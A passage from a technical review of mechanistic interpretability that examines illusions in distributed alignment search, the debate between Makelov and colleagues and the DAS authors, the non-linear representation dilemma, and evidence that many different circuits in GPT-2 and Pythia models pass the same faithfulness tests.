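Two dimensions are enough to see how. Let the first coordinate track the concept but have no connection to the output. Let the second coordinate affect the output but stay at zero on every ordinary input. Makelov and colleagues call these the disconnected and the dormant direction. Input A gives the activation (1, 0), input B gives (−1, 0), and the researcher patches along the diagonal $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $p_A = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $p_B = -1/\sqrt{2}$, so

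$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The patch changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, a value it never takes on ordinary inputs, and the output changes. Patching from B into A instead gives (0, −1) and pushes the output in the opposite direction. The diagonal therefore behaves exactly like a variable that stores the concept.

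None of the more obvious patches changes the output. Patching only the first coordinate fails because the output doesn't depend on it. Patching only the second fails because both inputs have zero there. Replacing B's whole activation with A's gives (1, 0), which also leaves the output unchanged.

The general case follows the same steps. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be a disconnected direction and $\mathbf{e}$ a dormant one, both of length one and at right angles, and let $\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e})/\sqrt{2}$. Since A and B do not differ along $\mathbf{e}$,

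$$p_A - p_B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\mathbf{d} \cdot (\text{act}_A - \text{act}_B).$$

If a matrix $W$ carries the activation onwards, then $W\mathbf{d} = 0$, and the patch changes the result by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\mathbf{d} \cdot (\text{act}_A - \text{act}_B)\big]\,W\mathbf{e}.$$

The bracket, which comes entirely from the disconnected part, determines the strength of the effect, and the factor $W\mathbf{e}$, from the dormant part, determines what the effect does. Makelov and colleagues also proved that the patch is strongest when $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ have equal shares, so optimising for a large effect favours mixing them.

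MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each one computes 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix maps to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix's *null space*, the set of directions it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden activation's total.

### An MLP layer between two groups of heads

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the IOI task, where GPT-2 small must name the person mentioned only once. Wang and colleagues had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second. The heads that copy the right name, mostly in layers 9 and 10, use this signal to attend to the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

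The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in that MLP's hidden activation, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. Their main score was the average share of the logit difference that a patch removes,

$$1 - \frac{LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{original}}},$$

where 0% means no change and anything above 100% means that the model now leans towards the wrong name. They also reported how often the wrong name overtook the right one, which is the IIA for this task.

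| What they patched | Logit difference removed (%) | IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its null-space part alone | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
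| Its null-space part alone | 13.9 | 0.4 |

The MLP rows fit the two-dimensional picture. Replacing the activation along one direction removed nearly half the logit difference, while replacing the entire activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect also disappeared when the direction's null-space part was removed, though that part by definition cannot affect the output. The null-space part separated the two sentence types much more clearly than the remainder did, and the two parts had similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, much as the proof predicts. The remainder was only approximately dormant, so it still had an effect of 13.5%.

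Patching more dimensions did not help. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62% of the logit difference, but this fell to 17% when the researchers patched the null-space and other parts separately.

DAS was more successful in the residual stream. Every direction there affects at least one later component, so for this comparison Makelov and colleagues defined the null space using only the three main name-copying heads. Removing the null-space part of the DAS direction reduced the patching score only slightly. They also calculated, without using DAS, which direction in the residual stream would shift those heads' attention most. The DAS direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with this direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the signal's source wrote different values along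 the DAS direction for the two sentence types. This evidence is much stronger than the patching score alone because it shows where the signal comes from and which components use it.

The residual stream's place in the network also helps. All the information about this word that later layers get from earlier ones passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there. In contrast, the real position signal does bypass the MLP layer.

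As a control, Makelov and colleagues then fed the layer's input to an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of normal size. They trained a DAS direction inside this MLP and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one in the trained layer. The effect therefore didn't require anything the layer had learned. It was enough for the layer to come after the heads that write the signal and before the heads that read it. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

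### Why a fact edit can work in the wrong layer

The same geometry may explain a puzzle about editing facts. ROME, a method from 2022, makes a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by adding a simple term to the output matrix of one MLP layer:

$$W' = W + \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}^\top.$$

For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the edit adds $(\mathbf{b} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a}$ to the layer's output. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ detects the subject, and $\mathbf{a}$ pushes the model towards the new answer. ROME edits a layer chosen by locating the fact with a form of activation patching. Hase and colleagues later found that edits also succeed in layers where, according to such tests, the fact is not stored.

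Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention on one direction $\mathbf{v}$ can closely imitate a ROME edit. The intervention subtracts $(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x})\mathbf{v}$ from the activation $\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ need not have length one, and so adds $-(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,W\mathbf{v}$ to the output. One part of $\mathbf{v}$ makes $W\mathbf{v}$ point along $\mathbf{a}$. The other part lies in the null space of $W$ and doesn't affect $W\mathbf{v}$, so it can be chosen to make $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ respond to the right subject. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the intervention and the edit were very similar on every measure they tried. Without the null-space part, the intervention raised the probability of the new answer by less than a thousandth of the possible increase.

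They also trained one DAS direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, to make the model give the answer for one subject when asked about the other. These patches often succeeded, but the effect vanished when the researchers removed the direction's null-space part or patched the whole MLP activation.

An edit is meant to change the model, so Makelov and colleagues don't count it as a fault when an edit works through a dormant direction. But a successful edit is not evidence that the layer had stored the fact.

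### The reply from the developers of DAS

In January 2024, all five researchers who wrote the DAS paper and two colleagues published *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept most of the observations but reject the word "illusion". Their central objection is that the definition also applies to explanations that everybody accepts.

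They show this on a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had built. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as the true carrier of the signal and the diagonal $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ as illusory, although patching either one from an input $x'$ changes the output to $x'$. But the third unit's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, also has a large component, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, in the null space of the output weights. Removing that component leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, patching the third unit gives an output of 5, while patching with the remainder gives 1.8, only 20% of the change. The test that showed the MLP direction to be illusory therefore also classifies the third unit, the accepted explanation, as illusory.

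The 20% depends on using the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching the line spanned by that part, which amounts to rescaling it to length one. The patch then gives 5, the full effect. In this calculation, rescaling makes the third unit look better, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the unit look worse.

This correction does not fix the test, though. The network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden units, so removing the null-space part of any direction leaves the same line. The rescaled patch therefore also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory diagonal. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the accepted direction. Neither version of the test picks out the illusory direction in this network, so Wu and colleagues' conclusion stands even though their figure is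 open to question.

Their broader argument is that an accurate representation will usually have some component in the null space of the next matrix, because activations vary with the inputs and nothing in training keeps this variation out of that space. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, and consider them "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". They also argue that the toy network can be correctly described in two ways. In their view, DAS correctly identifies a second copy of the input in a rotated version of the hidden layer, just as $x - x + x$ contains two positive copies of $x$.

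Next, they dispute that the experiments found the effect in real models. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the IOI sentences right, and they call an IIA so far below this, at 4.2%, a failure to find any relevant structure. In earlier work on Alpaca, a larger language model, they had seen values of around 85%. A patch's effect on the logit difference can also be large when the model's behaviour stays practically the same. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the remaining probability on the wrong name, removes about half the logit difference.

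The experiment on facts is open to a different objection, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. The direction only has to produce one known answer, so the experiment in effect tests the "algorithm" that always returns the answer from the source input. Wu and colleagues expect many directions to pass such a test without being informative about the model. Like any trained method, DAS needs many examples and a separate test set.

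### What remains in dispute

The criticism of the training set-up seems right for the experiment on facts, and it makes the DAS patches there considerably weaker evidence that the effect occurs in sensible uses of the method. It weakens the comparison with ROME less, because a ROME edit also changes one fact at a time. It does not apply to the IOI experiment, whose test sentences used new names and wording.

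The objection to the IOI score is stronger than Makelov and colleagues allow. They reply in advance that several heads write the position signal and several read it, so a single component that removes half the logit difference matters even if it seldom flips the answer. That is reasonable, and the example of 0.505 and 0.5025 is far from what happened. The average logit difference of 3.5 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7% of it lowers them to roughly 6 to 1. But a researcher who used IIA as the success criterion would have rejected this direction. The experiment therefore shows that a patch can have a substantial effect without revealing the mechanism, but not that this can happen with a high IIA in a real language model.

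The two groups largely agree on the measurements. In their replication, Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's activations. They concluded that the attention heads of that layer supply most of the signal, as Wang and colleagues had said. Geiger had joined Makelov and colleagues as a co-author by the time their paper appeared at a conference later in 2024.

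They disagree about how to describe the MLP. In the two-dimensional example, one description is that the first coordinate is disconnected and the second dormant. Another is that the layer carries the concept along both diagonals, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, whose effects on the output cancel exactly. Under the second description, the patch changes one of two real signals, so they no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that both descriptions are mathematically valid, and that rotating their toy network makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one. They prefer the first description because exact cancellation in nearly every MLP would be a strange coincidence, and because the effect appears even with random weights.

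The random control is the best argument Makelov and colleagues have. A random MLP does "represent" the position of a name in the sense that its activations vary with the position and a suitable change to them would affect the output. But this is not evidence about what training produced, which people who report a DAS direction usually want to describe. Wu and colleagues are right that a null-space component does not prove an error. Replacing the whole MLP layer's activations is a more informative check, although it assumes that the layer is a natural unit of the network. Makelov and colleagues defend that assumption on the grounds that attention heads and MLPs tend to have different functions.

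### Any algorithm can fit any network

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. In July 2025, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. An *alignment map* is any reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher applies the map, swaps the coordinates for one variable, reverses the map and lets the network run on. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

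- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it as the clear favourite.
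- The network has enough layers and neurons to assign one neuron to each variable in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. A simplified case with one variable and two coordinates shows the main trick. If the inputs are numbered, the map can send the activation for input $n$ to the point $(n, n)$, because different inputs have different activations. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input. The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, whose value can be calculated from the input, and the second is a spare.

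Swapping the first coordinate from input 7 into a run on input 3 gives the point (7, 3). No input produces this point by itself, so the map has not yet assigned it an activation, and the person constructing the map can choose one. They calculate what the algorithm would answer on input 3 if its variable had the value from input 7, then choose an activation that makes the network give this answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Each answer has uncountably many of them, and the swaps produce only countably many new points, so every point can have its own activation and the map stays reversible. Swapping input 3 into itself gives (3, 3), which already has the ordinary activation for input 3. The proof needs the last assumption here because the network must give the right answer with that activation.

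After this construction, every swap agrees with the algorithm and the IIA is 100%. But this is because the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers for every possible swap, much as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper contained prepared responses for texts with words removed. The network only turns the chosen activation into the corresponding answer, and a different algorithm would have fitted equally well with a different table. Circuits also have the problem that several explanations can pass one test.

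### Random networks and new names

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training would find such a map, which an existence proof does not show. They used reversible neural networks of different sizes as alignment maps. With rotations, they found the two equality variables of the equality task mainly in the early layers, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer map, the IIA was almost perfect in every layer, so the result did not show where the network computes equality. The most complex maps exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. Chance is 50%.

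The experiments on indirect object identification (IOI) used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse. With an eight-layer map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was at or near 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, even when fully trained, but the maps could still align the algorithm to them, though less accurately than before training.

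These results go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. This is probably because the score covers runs with a swap, where the map can supply the answer. Without a swap, applying the map and then reversing it changes nothing, so a random network performs as badly as before.

The experiments fall short of the theorem in other respects. The maps never aligned the equality network with an algorithm that merely copies the first object and computes the rest later. The IIA stayed at around 50%, probably because the maps were too small, since the first object seemed recoverable from the activations. More importantly, the IIA was low when the IOI test sentences used names that had not occurred in training, so the learned maps apparently relied on particular names.

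That check would have missed the problem with the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found. The direction worked on new names and sentence patterns because it depends on a general feature of the layer's position in the network. Repeating the search on random weights would have raised suspicion in both cases.

### Restricting the map to rotations

A rotation cannot store a table of answers, because it applies the same linear map to every activation. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to DAS as people normally use it. However, the restriction to rotations makes DAS useful only if the network stores its variables linearly, a tradeoff similar to the one between simple and flexible probes.

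Suppose a layer stores two variables in one plane, one as the distance from the centre and the other as the angle. Swapping the whole plane exchanges both variables, and swapping a single line through it garbles both. No rotation can isolate either variable, so DAS would give a low IIA, and a researcher might conclude that the layer doesn't contain them. A map that uses distance and angle as its coordinates would separate them. But once researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no agreed limit on how flexible those maps can be, and a flexible enough map can make any hypothesis fit. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

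It is unclear how often networks store things this way. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models placed the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and evidence that some recurrent networks, an older design, store sequences in a nonlinear form. The circle does not count against rotations, because it lies in a plane and a rotation can pick out the whole plane.

Linearity also does not guarantee that a successful swap means much, since the direction in the layer 8 MLP was as linear as possible. Geiger and colleagues had also tried DAS on random networks for the equality task. It could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, which they took as confirmation that DAS cannot create new behaviour out of random structure. But the IIA rose when they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because the search then had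 far more random structure to choose from. A random control therefore has to match the size of the layer relative to the task.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is some reason to believe that the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they see no alternative to weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They compared maps on several Pythia models, the largest of which began to learn the IOI task at around step 3,000 of training. On that model, the eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training, maps with one or two layers reached that level only later, and the rotation's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The rotation therefore seems the better instrument, because its score changed as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The rotation's IIA was also sometimes higher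 than the model's accuracy on the task, so even this linear map may have learned part of the task itself.

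## Different circuits that pass the same test, 2024 to 2026

Very different circuits from the same model can pass the same test. To test a circuit, a researcher selects some attention heads, MLPs and connections, ablates everything else, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Claims about circuits had seemed safer than claims that map an algorithm onto a network, because a circuit consists of the model's own parts. Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough map can fit any algorithm to a network that solves the task.

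### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small reads the residual stream, so it receives input from all earlier components. If each connection counts as an edge, the model is a graph with roughly 32,000 edges.

Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit largely by hand. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads in seven classes, including the "name-movers", which copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(X)$ the average logit difference when the components in $X$ run normally and all others are ablated.

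- *Faithfulness* requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
- *Completeness* requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Removing any set $K$ of the circuit's components should therefore affect the circuit and the model alike, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$.
- *Minimality* requires every component to contribute. For each component $v$ there should be some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

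Faithfulness alone is not enough, because a circuit could be faithful without including the backup heads, which are normally idle. If a researcher removes the main name-movers, the full model recovers part of the behaviour through the backup heads, but a circuit without backup heads does not. Completeness is the hardest criterion to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues concluded that the three criteria supported their explanation but also pointed to "remaining gaps in our understanding".

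Later methods automated the search. ACDC (2023) works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose replacement changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. It measures the change by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps. Other methods train an on-off switch for every edge. All of these methods look for edges that preserve the output, so a weakness in the faithfulness measure can also affect which circuit is found.

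### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that go into any faithfulness score. These include whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what to replace them with, and whether to ablate them at every token position. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

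Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges at particular positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating edges at those positions matches their description best, but it gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Scores fell when the replacement activations came from a single other sentence (*resampling*) instead of an average over many, and when the ablation covered every position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

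The score even depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 540%. On real sentences, Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such extremes are mostly harmless, because they tend to occur where the model's preference is weak and the score divides by a number close to zero. This seems right for the outliers, but it does not explain why the median moved.

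Some of the disagreement arises because different ablations give the circuit different tasks. The circuit only has to choose the name when activations outside it are replaced with averages over similar sentences, but when they are replaced with zeros, it also has to determine that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues conclude that an optimal circuit is defined only once the researcher specifies the ablation as well as the prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of language models from three families, reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

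### Counting every explanation of a small network

Even when the ablation is fixed, more than one circuit can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In this network, 85 circuits each reproduced the function perfectly when run alone.

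They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A neuron that adds its inputs, for example, takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. It computes OR if values above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if the boundary is 1.5 instead. Both readings fit the activations, and the choice for one neuron affects the options for the next. Each circuit had 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 combinations of circuit and reading. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

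Some of these alternatives differ only trivially, for example by one superfluous connection. But the different logic gates are competing explanations of what the network computes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. A language model has far more neurons but also far more tasks, so it is unclear from these experiments how many explanations it would have.

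### Two IOI subgraphs with little overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives in GPT-2 itself. They trained on-off switches to find a small set of edges that performs IOI when every other edge carries zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

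where $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ the set already found, and $\sigma(l_e)$ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the new search favours edge $e$.

This produced one subgraph with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every sentence. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in their union. When the researchers kept only what was outside a subgraph, accuracy was about 46% for both, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues treat this as evidence of completeness, though this test is weaker than Wang and colleagues' comparison over every subset. On other common benchmark tasks, pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies between 91.3% and 100%.

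Chen and colleagues explain this by the way a transformer adds up contributions. If the evidence for an answer is approximately a sum of small contributions from many edges, there are so many possible subsets of edges that some very different ones will have nearly the same total. Those subsets will give the same answer unless it depends on a tiny margin. Chen and colleagues prove that such subsets exist under mild assumptions, including that the model behaves approximately linearly near the inputs in question.

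The success criterion was also easy to meet. A subgraph only had to rank two names correctly, whereas a faithful account should also reproduce the probabilities the model assigns to those names and to other outputs. Using a method called Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues compared runs that optimised only for the task with runs that matched the model's whole output distribution. The lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6.4% in the task-only runs and 34.0% in the runs that matched the distribution. The stricter target therefore ruled out many of the alternatives, though the circuits still differed considerably.

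### A circuit of three edges

Edge counts are also a poor measure of how much the shared edges contribute to performance. Over 20 searches with the overlap penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every IOI subgraph, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. But these 11 edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and 20 random subgraphs of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Chen and colleagues nevertheless read the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

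The researchers then reduced the 11 edges to three, which form a single path from the input to the first MLP, then to attention head 10.7, and then to the output. With only these three edges, the model produced the right name 86.7% of the time.

The three-edge circuit may solve IOI by counting names. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a negative name-mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The circuit supplies the content the head copies but sets to zero the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice and the correct name's only once. If this explanation is correct, the circuit is a compliant solution that the ablation made possible by putting the head in a state it does not normally enter.

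Removing the three edges from the larger IOI subgraphs found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that could not use them never exceeded 80%. The small shared part was apparently essential, which weakens the headline figure of 4.1%.

Chen and colleagues reply that no single edge is indispensable. They split IOI into sentences where the right answer is the first name mentioned and sentences where it is the second, and for each half they found sparse, accurate subgraphs that avoided all three edges. However, the answer is always in the same position within each half, so a subgraph could succeed by copying the name from that position without detecting which name is repeated. They also removed the edges from the otherwise intact model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or more when they removed any one edge, but fell to about 31%, well below chance, when they removed any two. The single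 removals show that the model has other routes, but it is unclear why removing a second edge lowers accuracy so much when removing the first has already broken the path.

### Different edges with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits with different edges do different things. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.) They used a copying task in which the model sees five random words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word occurs in the training data, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

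Circuits for rare words were generally larger, but much of the difference that made the circuits look specialised came from the search. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges, hardly more than the 36.6% for circuits from different bands.

The circuits' function varied much less across conditions than their structure. Edges selected in only one condition improved accuracy in the others 81% to 97% as much as in their own. Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Swapping activations between bands made the model give the source band's answer, with an accuracy of at least 0.94 in the same four models.

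A failure to find differences means little unless the tests can detect them, so the researchers ran a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue meant copying from the prompt and another meant answering from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same pipeline found the difference in both structure and function.

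The study also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look better than they are. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, even if the search selected only one of those edges. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points.

The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues' search shows that an accurate subgraph may not be the only one, but it doesn't show that the subgraphs compute different things or that the intact model relies on each of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues' transfer tests can show that circuits are interchangeable on the inputs tested, but they cannot rule out a working circuit outside the shared core, because the search had no penalty for using that core. They could also miss specialisation at particular token positions, because each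 edge was kept or removed at all positions.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that sentences with different templates produced different circuits for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups with almost no edges in common. They infer that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. They may be right, but low overlap alone is weak evidence. A transfer test, which would run each circuit on the other group's sentences, would show whether the difference affects what the circuits can do.

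### Choosing between circuits of equal size

If many circuits are available, researchers need a score that favours the better ones. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness does this. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely a circuit's output distribution matched the full model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. They call two circuits of the same size *misranked* if the one with the higher faithfulness gave the model's answer less often on the second set of prompts.

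The following results are for circuits that four search methods found on four tasks in pretrained language models. The last column of each pair gives the average loss in held-out agreement, in percentage points, among misranked pairs:

| Search method | Misranked, resampling (%) | Loss | Misranked, zero ablation (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 1.82 | 44.1 | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 1.10 | 37.6 | 1.44 |
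| ACDC | 20.6 | 0.87 | 39.9 | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 1.96 | 42.9 | 11.75 |

The reversals under resampling have smaller consequences than their rates suggest, because a loss of one or two points means that the circuits were nearly equal. With 100 prompts and three replacement sentences for each, one point is about three answers out of 300. Some reversals are probably sampling noise. Others may occur because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still get a few close decisions wrong.

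Geng and colleagues found larger failures when they made the candidate circuits themselves by swapping edges in published circuits for others. One task was Greater-Than, where the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" and should choose a number above 12. The held-out measure was whether the number was high enough. Faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. Under zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

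However, the held-out measure is itself an intervention test. A circuit can't run without something in place of the missing parts, and Geng and colleagues always used resampling. The 53.4% therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, much as Miller and colleagues would predict, but it doesn't by itself prove that resampling is right. The reversals under resampling avoid this problem because both measures use resampling. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the answers without recovering the mechanism.

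They attribute misranking to the unusual inputs that the remaining components receive, which some circuits tolerate better than others. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a held-out difference of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded connections. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, reversed the preference on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the connection groups was enough.

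This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that they caused the typical misranking, because the search could try up to 50 sets per pair, and a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not compute. It would help to know how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking.

### An agent rewarded for faithful circuits

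Optimising directly for faithfulness makes these weaknesses more important. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning to remove edges from GPT-2 small. The agent begins with 3,000 edges preselected by EAP-IG, and after each cut its reward is the change in

$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - \lambda \max(0, \tau - f),$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $f$ the circuit's faithfulness and $\tau$ a target. The weight $\lambda$ is much larger than $w$. The agent therefore gains by removing edges until faithfulness falls below the target, after which further cuts usually cost more than they earn.

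Khadka recognised that such an agent might find circuits that satisfy the reward without capturing the mechanism, and applied three checks to its circuits for seven behaviours it had not seen in training:

- *Recovery* asks whether a circuit contains the components that earlier researchers had identified. The agent's circuits contained all seven for gendered pronouns, 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement and seven of eight for acronyms.
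- *Necessity* asks whether the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated. The faithfulness of what remained was between −0.05 and 0.04.
- *Specificity* asks whether the particular edges matter, by comparing the circuit with a random subgraph of the same size. The random subgraphs scored 0.00.

These checks rule out some failures, such as a score that any few hundred edges could achieve. But a random subgraph is easy to beat because it seldom contains an unbroken path that is useful for the task. A harder baseline is a circuit made of the same number of edges, those with the highest EAP-IG scores. The agent's circuits were at least as faithful as this baseline on nine of ten behaviours.

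Passing tests of necessity and specificity also does little to show that a circuit is unique. Chen and colleagues' two IOI subgraphs both pass a necessity test of this kind, since removing either one reduced accuracy to about chance, and both would presumably beat random subgraphs too. Measuring how much of the published circuit each one recovers might separate them, but only if the published circuit is the right standard. That measure also needs a base rate, because GPT-2 small has just 156 heads and MLPs, and a circuit with 480 edges, like the one for subject-verb agreement, may include many of the published components by chance.

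Minimality was the agent's clearest weakness. For IOI, it kept 1,123 edges at a faithfulness of 0.96, while ACDC reached 0.90 with 211. Many of the agent's edges may therefore contribute little, even though the circuit passes all three checks.

### A false finding or a fact about the model?

The search methods cause some of the differences between circuits that pass the same test. Edge Pruning's circuits were more alike when the method matched the full output distribution. Wu, Tonin and Cevher's improved version of EAP-IG generally gave circuits that were at least as stable as the original's when the researchers drew new sentences from the same template. If different runs of one search return different sets of edges that do the same job, a researcher would be wrong to report each set as a separate mechanism.

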